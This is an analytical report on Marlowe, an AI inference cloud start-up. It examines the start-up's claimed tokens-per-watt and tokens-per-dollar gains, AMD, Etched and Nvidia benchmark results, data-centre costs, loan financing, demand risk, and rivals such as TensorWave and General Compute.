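For example, Nvidia sells its Blackwell generation, the one before Rubin, both as ordinary servers with eight GPUs (B200 and B300) and as racks with 72 (GB200 and GB300). *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found that the servers produced more tokens per dollar than the racks on MiniMax M3, an open model. One reason was that the router, the program that assigns each request to a group of GPUs, could not keep up with the rack as conversations became longer and more numerous.

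Two improvements can also avoid the same waste. An operator can avoid repeating prefill by buying GPUs with more memory for users' caches, or by moving caches to the server's ordinary memory when the GPUs are full. In the same tests, a B300 server found 91% of the text it needed in GPU memory and about 1% in ordinary memory. A B200 server, which has less GPU memory and was serving about half as many users, found 73% and nearly 20%. Both avoided about 92% of the prefill. Moving caches helped the B200 server a great deal but added almost nothing on the B300, so an operator who added up the full gains from both improvements would count the same savings twice.

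Power management is mostly separate from Marlowe's other layers. Chips, networking and software all affect how long a step takes, so their gains are the most likely to overlap.

### What a million tokens costs

Tokens per watt is short for tokens per second divided by the watts drawn, which is the same as tokens per joule of energy. Tokens per dollar is the number of tokens divided by everything the operator spent to produce them. Sellers usually quote the inverse, the cost per million tokens:

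**Cost per million tokens = (C ÷ (8,760 × L) + P × E) ÷ (0.0036 × T × U)**

- C is the purchase price and L is the lifetime in years (a year has 8,760 hours).
- P is the power drawn in kilowatts, including cooling, and E is the price of a kilowatt-hour.
- T is the throughput at full load, in tokens per second.
- U is the utilisation, the share of that throughput that customers actually use.

The top line is the cost of one hour, and the bottom line is the number of tokens produced in that hour, in millions.

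AMD has not published the throughput of its Helios rack on a coding agent's work, so the example uses one from Nvidia. In November, NVIDIA (2026) reported a provisional result for 32 Rubin GPUs running Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights. They produced 41,414 tokens a second, or 1,294 per GPU, while each user received about 50. At the same rate per GPU, the 72 GPUs in a Helios rack would produce about 93,000 tokens a second.

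If the rack costs $5.25 million, the middle of the reported range, and lasts five years, it costs $119.90 an hour. Electricity adds $23.60 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, assuming the rack draws its maximum of 246 kilowatts and cooling takes a fifth more. The total is $143.50 an hour. At 60% utilisation the rack produces about 201 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost 71.4 cents.

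| Change | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 71.4 cents |
| 20% more throughput | 59.5 cents |
| 72% utilisation instead of 60% | 59.5 cents |
| Rack price 20% lower | 59.5 cents |
| Lifetime of six years instead of five | 61.5 cents |
| 20% less power | 69.1 cents |

The example leaves out the building, networks between racks, staff and interest. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates that owning and running a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, including the data centre. The Helios example comes to only $1.99, so the true cost is probably well above 71 cents.

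Throughput matters most because it varies far more than the other inputs. A buyer might negotiate 20% off a rack, but the same rack can produce many times more tokens with one model or at one speed than another. Utilisation comes next, since a site that is 80% busy produces twice as much per dollar as an identical site that is 40% busy. Signing customers who use its racks around the clock could help Marlowe more than any of its engineering, but it would help a conventional cloud just as much.

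The table also shows why it is difficult to claim the same multiple for watts and dollars. Cutting power by 20% raises tokens per watt by 25% but tokens per dollar by only about 3%, because electricity is about a sixth of the cost in the example. The saving is worth more at a site that has run out of power and can use the saved power to install extra racks. A cheaper chip improves tokens per dollar but leaves tokens per watt unchanged. To double both, Marlowe has to get about twice as many tokens from equipment with the same price and power draw.

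Some of AMD's other customers could also end up paying much less for the racks. AMD's deals with OpenAI and Meta include share options, which SemiAnalysis calculates could return about 105% of what the two companies spend if AMD's shares reach $600 and both companies buy enough. If the rack were free, the cost in the example would fall to about 12 cents. Marlowe is not known to have a similar deal.

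### Why a figure needs a speed and a model

Batching users' requests increases a rack's total output but slows each user's answer, so an operator can get almost any throughput by changing how fast it serves each user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes one configuration in which raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. A cloud serving each user at 25 tokens a second could therefore claim nearly 30 times the output of a rival running identical hardware at 260.

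Even with both speeds stated, there may be no clear winner. TileRT, a program that runs a whole model as one continuous GPU kernel, gave a single user 340 tokens a second on a B200 server. The best earlier result in the same benchmark was 181, on a GB300 rack. But the TileRT server processed 160 tokens a second per GPU, including prompt tokens, while an ordinary GB300 setup processed about 240 per GPU and gave each user 154. TileRT is better for a customer who pays for speed, but someone who wants cheap tokens would do better with the ordinary setup.

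The number format and the use of speculative decoding, which guesses tokens ahead, can also be enough to reverse a ranking of chips by cost. AMD objects in *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* that a cost comparison by Nvidia used four-bit numbers and guessed three tokens ahead, both of which favoured Nvidia. AMD reports that, with eight-bit numbers and no guessing, its MI355X ran DeepSeek-R1 at a lower cost per token than an Nvidia GB300 rack at 60 or more tokens a second per user. AMD chose those conditions for its own benefit, since a customer who wants cheap tokens will normally turn guessing on.

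### What independent tests show about AMD

The most useful public comparison is SemiAnalysis's InferenceX. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced it under its earlier name in October 2025, with measures that included cost per million tokens and output per megawatt. Since August 2026 it has included AgentX, which replays the timing and text lengths of real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. These sessions are very close to the work Marlowe's first site will do. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, half of the prompts had more than 88,000 tokens and half of the answers had fewer than about 413.

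Quilici and colleagues compared AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's Blackwell chips on five large open models. The results varied with the model, the speed and the serving program.

| Model | Conditions | Result for the MI355X |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SGLang, against B200 with vLLM | Equal per dollar until 21 August 2026, then behind |
| Kimi K3 | AMD's own program, ATOM, against GB300 with vLLM, at 40 to 60 seconds per request | More output per dollar |
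| GLM 5.3 | SGLang on both, 150 tokens a second per user | Up to 5 times as expensive per token |
| Qwen3.5 397B | SGLang on both, 90 tokens a second per user | Less than a twentieth of Nvidia's performance |
| MiniMax M3 | Long coding sessions | Far behind |

Quilici and colleagues say the GLM 5.3 gap is so wide that free AMD chips would not close it. In the formula, an operator with free chips still pays for the building and electricity. If those make up more than a fifth of the normal cost, free chips lower the cost per token by less than a factor of five.

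These results support the founders' view that software limits the performance of other chips. With ATOM, the same MI355X beat a GB300 rack per dollar on GLM 5.3 over part of the speed range. Most AI laboratories avoid ATOM because it lacks features they need, so an operator that could run it reliably or bring its improvements into vLLM would gain a lot. But AMD wrote ATOM, and every other buyer of AMD chips can use it. A lead can also disappear quickly, as it did on DeepSeek when an update to vLLM put the B200 ahead within days.

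*AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026), a test by the research firm Signal65, comes closest to the gain Marlowe promises. It compared an eight-GPU AMD server rented from the neocloud TensorWave with an eight-GPU Nvidia server rented from RunPod.

| Model | Throughput of MI355X against B200 | Tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 times | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1.27 times | 2.11 times |
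| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.85 times | 1.42 times |

Dividing the last column by the middle one gives about 1.66 for every model, so the AMD server must have cost about 40% less to rent. Most of the advantage came from this lower price. Renters benefit whatever the reason for it, but the test does not show that TensorWave's costs were 40% lower. The company could have accepted a smaller profit, and AMD is one of its investors.

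AMD did much worse when measured by power. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) counts how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt at a required speed. According to Forkast, a GB300 rack served 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second, nearly 26 times an MI355X server's 3,551. Artificial Analysis set up the AMD server without a submission from AMD, so better tuning would probably narrow the gap. The test also compared a 72-GPU rack with an eight-GPU server, and Helios should remove that disadvantage.

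AMD does better on MLPerf Inference, the industry's older benchmark. In the September 2026 round, a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X GPUs had the highest output on DeepSeek-R1, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia's largest Blackwell entries had only 288 GPUs, so this result indicates little about output per chip, watt or dollar. AMD also beat Nvidia's GB200 on an older Llama model, while Nvidia's GB300 led on gpt-oss-120B.

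None of these AMD results is for the MI455X, the GPU Marlowe plans to install. AMD claimed that the MI455X has 34 times the throughput of the MI355X, but Live in the Future's *AMD Says Its New GPU Is 34× Faster. Read Footnote 7* attributes only a six- to eightfold gain to the chip's design. Even that gain would completely change the comparison. SemiAnalysis expects to add the MI455X to InferenceX before the end of 2026, and the chip's result on AgentX will be the best early evidence about Marlowe's second site.

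### The missing results for Etched

Etched appears not to have submitted results to either benchmark. Quilici and colleagues list the chips in InferenceX, all from Nvidia and AMD, and those due later in 2026, which include Google's. Etched is on neither list. HardverFokusz.hu names only AMD, Nvidia and Intel in its account of the September MLPerf round.

Outsiders cannot make a rough estimate from specifications either. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* describes an index from the research group Epoch AI that compares chips by their memory and links as well as their arithmetic, but Etched keeps its memory figures private.

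### A moving baseline

Marlowe compares its future sites with "conventional GPU clouds", but those clouds are replacing their hardware too. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin and Blackwell racks on DeepSeek-R1, using measurements the neocloud CoreWeave made on a pre-production Rubin rack. Nvidia has since published results for longer sessions.

| Test | Speed per user | Rubin's output per megawatt against GB300 |
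|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, single questions | Up to 100 tokens a second | About 2 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, single questions | About 200 | About 4 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, single questions | 300 | 5.4 times |
| Kimi K3, agents' sessions (MLPerf Endpoints) | About 50 | 11 times |
| Coding sessions (Nvidia's own AgentX run) | 160 | Up to 30 times |

The two highest figures probably overstate the difference. In the Kimi K3 test, the GB300 system handled one request per GPU at a time and the Rubin system handled 32. That suggests the GB300 was near its top speed, or that its software was poorly tuned for a new model. Ibarra and colleagues found the same effect at 300 tokens a second, where the ratio rose because the GB300 could barely run at that speed. MLPerf's organisers had not yet verified the Rubin result when Nvidia published it.

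The twofold gain at ordinary speeds is better supported. In September's MLPerf round, a 72-GPU Rubin rack was 95% faster than a GB300. The gain per dollar is smaller because Rubin costs more. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Rubin produces about 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as a GB200 rack at up to 100 tokens a second per user, and 3 times as many at 200.

Suppose Marlowe does achieve two to three times the output of today's Blackwell clouds. Against a cloud with Rubin racks, it would then have the following advantage:

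| Speed per user | Per watt | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens a second | 1.0 to 1.5 times | 1.3 to 2.0 times |
| About 200 | 0.5 to 0.75 times | 0.7 to 1.0 times |

Marlowe would still save money for a customer who wants cheap tokens at a moderate speed, but a customer who wants fast answers would do as well or better with Rubin. Conventional clouds should have Rubin in service before Marlowe's AMD site opens in 2027. Nvidia's November entry was in MLPerf's category for systems that customers can already buy or rent.

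Marlowe may instead mean two to three times the output of a Rubin cloud. If Helios reaches the 30% lead over Rubin in tokens per dollar that AMD claims, doubling Rubin's output would require the gains from the other three layers to multiply to 1.54. That is about 15% from each layer, which is within Marlowe's range. Tripling it would require 32% from each.

But conventional clouds are improving those same three layers. CoreWeave reports that its first Blackwell racks became much faster over several months as it tuned scheduling, networking and software, and it expects the same with Rubin. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia's software work raised performance by a factor of up to 1.6 between two MLPerf rounds. That maximum is about what Marlowe would get from a 10% gain in each of five layers, and Nvidia's customers got it on hardware they already owned. Marlowe gains an advantage only to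 the extent that it improves more than its competitors over the same period.

Marlowe would also have to compete with any cloud that has already recovered the cost of its older Blackwell racks. Such a cloud can cut prices almost to the cost of power and operations, and Marlowe would have to match those prices while still paying for new equipment.

### A test at the first site

Marlowe could test the per-watt half of the claim within weeks of opening, with a single Etched rack. AgentX is open source, so Marlowe could run it without waiting for SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that the recorded sessions keep the length and timing of requests but remove the customers' code. Replaying the coding company's own traffic would be an even better test, if that customer agreed.

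A fair test would run the same model on the Etched rack and on a rented Rubin rack in the same month. Both would have to meet the same speed requirements, such as 50 tokens a second per user and a first token within 5 seconds for 90% of requests. Quilici and colleagues give 5 seconds as about the longest wait most live services accept. Testers would also have to score the answers, because a rack can gain speed by using lower-precision numbers that make the model worse.

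The power figure should come from a meter that covers prefill, decode and cooling. InferenceX normally divides output by the power of the decode GPUs alone, while CoreWeave counted every GPU. Ibarra and colleagues had to recalculate their own results before comparing the two.

Marlowe could test whether its improvements compound by measuring the rack's output with none of them, then with each one alone, and finally with all of them. Four gains of 15% should compound to 1.75 times the original output. If the total were only 1.4 times, some of the improvements would be removing the same waste.

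Tokens per dollar will take longer to establish. Calculating it requires several months of real utilisation data, including faults and nights when demand is low, and the price of the racks, which neither Marlowe nor Etched has to publish. Outsiders may have to judge by what the coding company pays and whether it renews its contract.

Marlowe would first have to name its baseline. On Kimi K3 at about 50 tokens a second per user, the GB300's verified MLPerf result is 37 tokens a second per kilowatt and Rubin's provisional result is 410. Doubling the GB300's result would take 74 tokens a second per kilowatt, and doubling Rubin's would take about 820.

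## What a site costs, who pays and whether it can be filled

Marlowe could run that test with one rack, but a site of several tens of megawatts needs about a hundred racks, plus a building and a power supply. That costs far more than Marlowe has raised, so it will have to borrow much of the money or find partners to provide it. Lenders and partners will want to know whether the site's capacity will stay in use.

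### The cost of a megawatt

*AI Value Chain* (Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the investment research firm Bernstein, gives the most detailed recent estimate of the cost of a data centre filled with Nvidia's Rubin racks. Each rack costs about $9.1 million and draws 220 kilowatts. Racks use 78% of the site's power, and cooling and other equipment use the rest, so each rack needs about 281 kilowatts in all. A megawatt therefore supports 3.56 racks, which cost $32 million. Everything outside the racks costs another $15 million, for a total of $47 million per megawatt.

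| Part of the site | Millions of dollars per megawatt |
|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 18.0 |
| Server processors and their memory | 3.5 |
| Storage | 4.6 |
| Networking | 4.3 |
| Cooling, power parts and frame inside the rack | 1.8 |
| Land, building, power supply and cooling outside the rack | 15.0 |
| Total | about 47 |

Bernstein's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) estimated a total of $35 million per megawatt for the previous Nvidia generation. Generators, transformers and backup batteries made up about 15% of that, or $5 million. If that amount has not changed much, electrical equipment accounts for about a third of the $15 million spent outside the racks.

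The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, was probably repeating Bernstein's estimate of $47 million, not confirming it independently. Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* that the chairman gave the same total, the same rack price and the same count of 3,557 racks per gigawatt. Two independent estimates would be unlikely to produce exactly the same rack count.

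Morgan Stanley's estimate is lower, at about $7.8 million for a Rubin rack, according to Zafar in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. At that price, the total would be $43 million per megawatt. Bernstein attributes most of the difference to memory. It expects buyers to pay $53 per gigabyte for HBM4 in 2027, up from about $17.

Estimates also differ in whether they count server power or total facility power, which includes cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 million per megawatt of server power but about $30 million per megawatt of facility power. Bernstein's $47 million is per megawatt of facility power. Marlowe has not said which it means by "tens of megawatts". If it means server power, its sites will cost more than the figures below.

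### What $277 million buys

Marlowe's second site should cost less per megawatt than a Rubin site because AMD's racks are cheaper. With Bernstein's allowance for cooling, a megawatt supports 3.17 Helios racks, which cost about $17 million at the reported price. If the building costs the same $15 million, the total is about $32 million.

That could be too low, because the reported price may not include the networks between racks and may reflect older memory prices. Each rack holds 31,000 gigabytes of HBM4, so the price rise Bernstein expects would add about $1.1 million per rack.

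| Equipment | Cost per megawatt | What $277 million buys | Cost of a 30-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin racks and building | $47 million | 5.9 MW | $1.4 billion |
| Helios racks and building | $32 million | 8.8 MW | $950 million |
| The same with dearer memory | $35 million | 7.9 MW | $1.06 billion |
| Helios racks only, in a leased building | $17 million | 17 MW | $500 million |

The round would therefore pay for less than a third of one 30-megawatt AMD site. Even if Marlowe leased the building and spent all the money on racks, it could fill only a little over half of the site. Etched has not published a rack price, so the cost of the first site is unknown, but on these figures $277 million would not cover both sites whatever the first one cost.

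Marlowe's $277 million round falls far short of the cost of even one full site, which is easy to miss when the round is compared with campuses costing tens of billions. Nexithon Technologies calls the size of the round deliberate restraint, because it lets Marlowe take the sensible step of proving its model at one site before committing to a huge campus.

Sites of this size can fit in existing buildings. Lambda, another neocloud, planned to convert a building in Kansas City into a 24-megawatt data centre with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Marlowe would avoid most of the upfront cost of $15 million per megawatt if it leased such a building, but it would repay the landlord through rent.

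### How a single site gets its money

Financing usually starts with a customer that agrees to rent racks for several years, ideally on "take-or-pay" terms, under which it pays whether or not it uses them. The operator then sets up a separate company to own the racks and receive the customer's payments. A lender lends to that company and takes the racks and the contract as collateral. If the site fails, the lender can seize the racks but usually has no claim on the operator's other sites.

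The building often has its own owner, who has borrowed against it separately. The chip maker may also help by accepting payment over time or guaranteeing part of the loan. The operator puts in the rest as equity, which takes the first losses.

Whether a site gets funded depends partly on its customer's finances. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins told The Information that capital markets will always fund sites with "investment-grade customer contracts", meaning contracts with companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Nebius, another neocloud, has a contract with Meta that effectively guarantees demand for its computing, according to the same article. Marlowe's main customer at its first site is an unnamed AI coding company. Few such companies have investment-grade ratings, and a young one may need to raise its next funding round to pay Marlowe.

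Three signed customers still put Marlowe well ahead of some developers. AIB Data Centers told investors that four planned sites could bring in $6.56 billion over 12 years. EconoTimes' *AIB Data Centers Shows $6.56 Billion in Illustrative Contract Value* (2026) found that none of the four had a customer and three had no signed agreement with a power company. Marlowe's third site has only a letter of intent, which puts it closer to AIB's sites than to Marlowe's first.

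InternetUA reports that Marlowe also plans to help customers finance their infrastructure. For example, a customer might own the racks and pay Marlowe to run them. Marlowe would then need much less capital, but it would earn a service fee instead of the full rental income. It would also face established competition. The Next Web reports that the Nvidia-backed start-up Volta has a $5 billion pool of bank financing for its customers, 18 times the size of Marlowe's round.

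### How long the racks last and what they would sell for

A 30-megawatt AMD site in a leased building would hold 95 Helios racks with 6,840 GPUs, which cost $500 million. This example assumes that customers rent every GPU for $3.50 an hour, close to the $3.57 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates it costs to own and run a Rubin GPU.

- Rent from customers brings in about $210 million a year.
- Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $21 million.
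- The lease costs about $58 million, if the landlord wants 13% a year on a $450 million building. Epoch AI uses that percentage to spread the cost of a facility over its life.
- Staff and repairs cost perhaps $10 million.

That leaves $120 million a year to repay a loan. A cautious lender might want $1.30 of income for every $1.00 due, which limits the payments to $92 million a year. At 10% interest, the size of the loan depends on how many years of payments the lender will count on.

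| Years of repayment | Largest loan | Share of the racks' price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $230 million | 46% |
| 4 | $293 million | 59% |
| 5 | $350 million | 70% |
| 6 | $402 million | 80% |

The number of years depends on the customer's contract and on how long the racks remain worth running. Epoch AI estimates the total cost of running a gigawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell racks at about $8.5 million per megawatt a year. That rises to $13 million if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 million if it lasts seven.

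The lender also has to consider that the customer may default. Suppose the loan is repaid in four equal yearly payments and the customer stops paying after the first. About 78% of the loan is still outstanding, and the lender wants to recover it by selling the racks.

| Resale value after one year | Largest safe loan | Equity needed for $500 million of racks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the original price | $382 million | $118 million |
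| 40% | $255 million | $245 million |
| 20% | $127 million | $373 million |

The lender will normally offer the smaller of the two limits. At 60% resale value, the four-year contract sets the smaller limit, which is $293 million. At 40%, resale value sets the smaller limit, and Marlowe has to provide $245 million for one site, or 88% of its seed round. At 20%, the seed round is too small to cover Marlowe's share of the site.

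These percentages are assumptions, but they show how much Marlowe's plans depend on a lender's opinion of its chips. They also suggest that the two sites will start small. If Marlowe spent $150 million on Etched racks without borrowing, and the racks cost as much per kilowatt as AMD's, it could fill about 9 megawatts. Assuming the 40% resale value, the remaining $127 million would support about 16 megawatts at the AMD site. This leaves nothing for salaries, so the actual capacity would be somewhat lower.

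### Why lenders may prefer Nvidia's chips

Lenders can study how Nvidia's older chips have performed. Robbins told The Information that the V100 and A100, from 2017 and 2020, still earn strong returns well beyond their expected lives. CoreWeave benefits when lenders believe this. The claim is about rental income, not resale prices, and an old chip with no debt left on it can look very profitable even at a low rent. Still, customers are willing to pay for Nvidia chips several generations old.

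Rasgon and colleagues explain that when computing is scarce, it makes sense to keep old GPUs running even if new ones offer far more for the money. They add that an operator that runs out of power or space may have to unplug working GPUs to make room for better ones. A six-year life therefore depends partly on operators continuing to find new sites. If Marlowe is right that power is scarce, operators may replace old chips sooner than Marlowe's lenders would like.

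A lender would have almost no basis for estimating the resale value of Etched's racks, because they have no second-hand market. A buyer would also need Etched's software and spare parts, so the resale value depends on the survival of a very young company. A lender could reasonably assume a resale value of 20% or less.

Helios should do better, because several large buyers will have engineers who know the machine. But it is too new for anyone to know what a two-year-old rack sells for.

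A chip manufacturer can remove much of this uncertainty by backing the loan. Early in 2026 Reuters reported that AMD had agreed to backstop a $300 million loan from Goldman Sachs to the cloud company Crusoe to buy AMD chips. If Crusoe could not find customers, AMD would rent the chips itself. Goldman could then rely on AMD's income instead of guessing at resale values.

That loan is about the size Marlowe would need for the AMD site in the example, so how soon the site fills up could depend on a similar promise. The promise behind the Crusoe loan may also mean that Goldman Sachs did not want to rely on Crusoe and the chips alone. AMD is not known to have guaranteed any of Marlowe's debts. Etched could offer a guarantee, but it would be worth much less, because a downturn that emptied Marlowe's site would probably hurt Etched as well.

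### Whether demand really outruns supply

Lewis's recollection that Microsoft was "always oversold" is good evidence that its teams wanted more computing than they had, but weaker evidence about demand in the wider market. Teams inside a company often pay less than an outside customer would, or nothing, so they ask for more than they would at the market price. Microsoft also had other makers' processors partly idle, so its shortage was mainly of chips that could run the newest models without extra work.

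The evidence from 2026 is stronger. Rasgon and colleagues described a severe shortage of computing in June. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, even though the company was turning customers away for lack of capacity. In September, Raghuram and colleagues wrote that companies were leasing GPUs at record prices and that OpenAI and Anthropic could grow only as fast as they added computing.

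Raghuram and colleagues were explaining an investment in Gimlet Labs, which profits from a shortage, and they gave no prices. A record rent for the newest chip also wouldn't prove a shortage, because each generation of GPU costs more than the last. A rise in the rent of the same chip from one year to the next would be much better evidence.

Bernstein's analysts had no such stake in Gimlet. In the same June report, they expected CoreWeave's shares to fall by a third, from about $100 to $67. They evidently believed that a company renting out computing could be a poor investment at its current price even if computing was scarce. The profit from scarcity can go to the chip maker, the landlord or the lender instead.

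Power is a bottleneck, but its severity is unclear. Digital Watch's *Turner & Townsend report finds power access threatens AI data centre construction* quotes Paul Barry of Turner & Townsend, a construction consultancy, calling power availability "a critical barrier". *AI Inference Systems Startup Marlowe Raises $277M* (Blake, 2026) says that about half of the American data centres due in 2026 have faced delays or cancellations, mostly because of power, and that transformers take years to arrive. Blake gives no source for either claim. Bernstein's industry contacts were less worried about power in June 2026 than a year earlier, because ways around the problem seemed to be working.

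One way to avoid the wait for a grid connection is to build where the grid already has spare capacity. Torus, a start-up that raised $500 million in November, does this with ready-made modules, and Nexithon Technologies puts Torus's building time at 12 weeks. Marlowe's sites are small enough for the same approach, but it would be competing with Torus and others for that capacity. Marlowe must already have power for its first two sites, or be close to getting it, since neither could open on schedule after a wait of several years. The third site is more likely to face that wait.

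Marlowe also cites a 40% rise in data centre construction costs since 2020. That is quite plausible, since it works out at 6% to 7% a year, and Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* found that the cost per watt of conventional, air-cooled data centres rose 5.5% in 2025. AI data centres with liquid cooling cost 7% to 10% more, according to Digital Watch.

Blake reports that the cost per square foot has risen much more steeply, by about 38% since 2025. Cost per watt is the better measure for Marlowe because operators are packing far more power into each square foot, which would raise the cost per square foot even if a megawatt cost the same as before.

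The 40% rise in construction costs since 2020 is weaker evidence of scarcity than Marlowe implies. American consumer prices rose by more than a quarter over the same period, so the increase after inflation is closer to 10%. The building is also only about a third of the cost of a Rubin site. If its $15 million per megawatt includes the 40% rise, that rise accounts for about $4.3 million. The increase in HBM4 prices that Bernstein expects would add $2.7 million in little more than a year.

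Computing power was probably scarce when Marlowe raised its money. But a site that opens in 2027 with a four-year loan needs customers until 2031, and evidence from the summer of 2026 is not enough to tell whether it will have them.

### Signs of weaker demand and tighter credit

The computing shortage could also ease, and the early signs would be hard to interpret. A fall in AI share prices would not prove that computing had become plentiful, because share prices reflect what investors expect over many years and can fall because they were too high.

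Slower revenue growth at a big AI developer could also have several causes: customers wanted less, they had moved to a competitor, or the developer lacked the computing capacity to serve more of them. The last two would leave plenty of demand for Marlowe. If customers wanted less AI overall, GPU rents should start to fall, probably before any data centre operator reported trouble.

Bad news of either kind would affect financing more directly, and Marlowe already faces strong competition for credit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. These companies would then have to use savings or borrow, and most lenders would rather lend to them than to a start-up with 30 employees. If lenders become more cautious, Marlowe will have trouble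 borrowing before the larger companies do.

Funding for new sites was still available in early December. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) describes new site agreements involving Blackstone, Amazon's cloud division and the developer Hut 8, among others. Marlowe's round suggests that investors were still willing to pay for new sites in November, although they may have agreed on the price weeks earlier. Marlowe's first request for a large loan will be a better test of whether funding is still available.

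### What a glut would do to a small operator

With a $255 million loan, the AMD site brings in $210 million a year. Loan payments take about $80 million of that, and rent, electricity and staff take $90 million, which leaves Marlowe $40 million. If every rack stays busy, Marlowe breaks even at about $2.84 an hour per GPU, so it can survive a 19% fall in the rental price.

Suppose the rental price falls by 40%, to $2.10, and Marlowe has no long contracts. Its income drops to $126 million and it is $44 million a year short. It could not count on other operators closing, because once they have bought the racks and signed the lease, running them costs only about 50 cents an hour per GPU. Renting at any price above that is better than shutting down, so the surplus of computing can last until the chips wear out or demand catches up.

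Having few customers makes the problem worse. If three customers each rent a third of the site and one leaves, Marlowe loses $70 million a year and saves perhaps $7 million in electricity. That leaves it $23 million short, even at the same rental price. A large cloud company with thousands of customers could fill the empty third or absorb the loss for a year. Marlowe would have to find a new tenant quickly, and at the Etched site that tenant's model would also have to run well on Etched's racks.

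Long contracts protect against most of this if the customer can pay. With four-year take-or-pay contracts at $3.50, the 40% price fall wouldn't affect Marlowe's income until the contracts ended, but customers would be paying $84 million a year more than the market price. A company like Microsoft would still pay. A start-up might demand a lower price or go bankrupt, because the downturn that lowered GPU rents would probably have made it harder for the start-up to raise money too.

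Contracts often let the customer cancel if the site opens late or the machines miss a promised speed, and both are real possibilities with first-generation racks. A contract priced by the token protects Marlowe much less than one for whole racks, unless the customer also promises to buy a minimum amount. Marlowe has not published the length or terms of its three contracts, which would be better evidence of its financial safety than the size of its seed round.

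Marlowe could reduce the danger by asking for several months' payment in advance and by matching the length of each loan to the customer contract that backs it. Customers will accept such terms more readily during a shortage, so it should ask for them now. But Marlowe would gain nothing from further rent increases on racks under these contracts.

Building one site at a time also limits Marlowe's potential losses. If each site has its own company and its own loan, a failure at the AMD site would cost Marlowe up to $245 million of equity but would not by itself cause the Etched site to fail. If a glut came before Marlowe had committed to a third site, it could wait and buy racks or lease buildings cheaply from struggling operators. But it would need cash for that, and two sites of the planned size would have used nearly all of the seed round.

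## Other sellers of computing on non-Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's response

Marlowe is not the first company to sell AI computing on chips from Nvidia's competitors. Several others have raised hundreds of millions of dollars to do it, and one of them, Groq, has since begun installing Nvidia's hardware.

### TensorWave

TensorWave, a neocloud in Las Vegas, is the closest match to Marlowe's second site. It uses only AMD chips and refuses to deal with Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data center infrastructure startup TensorWave raises $350M* (2026). TensorWave raised $350 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.55 billion, which the Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development's *TensorWave Secures $350M in Funding, Marking Major Milestone for Nevada Innovation* (2026) identifies as post-money. The new investors therefore got about 23% of the company, similar to the share Marlowe's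 investors got. Marlowe's $1.15 billion valuation is about three-quarters of TensorWave's, although TensorWave has customers running on its GPUs and Marlowe had not opened a site.

AMD's venture arm and the investment firm Magnetar co-led TensorWave's round. AMD will get some of its money back as orders, since TensorWave plans to spend part of the new capital on clusters of AMD's MI355X chips. Magnetar's investment is therefore better evidence than AMD's that outsiders believe in the business.

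TensorWave targets ordinary enterprises rather than the giant cloud companies (Jander, 2026, *TensorWave Scores $350 Million to Advance Its AMD Cloud*). Enterprises usually sign smaller contracts, so TensorWave needs more customers, but losing one does less damage. Marlowe, by comparison, is starting with three customers.

TensorWave (2026) announced in July that it had adopted Helios, AMD's newest rack, for both training and inference. When Marlowe's AMD site opens, it will compete with a company that sells the same machine and has run earlier AMD GPUs for years. In Signal65's test, TensorWave's AMD server cost about 40% less to rent than an Nvidia server elsewhere. Marlowe can't undercut that price just by choosing AMD, so any advantage has to come from its software, its power costs or how well it fits the site to a customer.

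TensorWave is good evidence that a company can raise money and rent out GPUs without Nvidia, but weaker evidence that doing so is profitable.

### General Compute

General Compute is closer to Marlowe's whole plan than TensorWave is, because it buys chips from several start-ups. Sacra's *General Compute* describes a mix of GPUs and inference chips from Cerebras, SambaNova and Positron. Customers can rent a whole server and control its software, or pay to send requests to an address, called an "endpoint", and have General Compute run the model. The company also proposes to split prefill and decode between different chips. Marlowe has not announced such a split.

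In practice, General Compute's mix of chips has been narrower. Sacra's *Groq Closest Analog to General Compute* says the service runs on SambaNova's SN40L chip and also depends on SambaNova's software. General Compute is waiting for the newer SN50. Data Phoenix's *General Compute raises 15M to build inference neocloud on SambaNova chips* reports that the company claims to have $300 million worth on order, 20 times the size of its $15 million seed round.

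In July 2026 the investment firm Upper90 agreed to lend General Compute up to $400 million for hardware, starting with $100 million and adding more as customers sign up, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference cloud operator General Compute raises $400M in debt financing* (2026). The seed round and the first $100 million would together cover at most 38% of the SN50 order.

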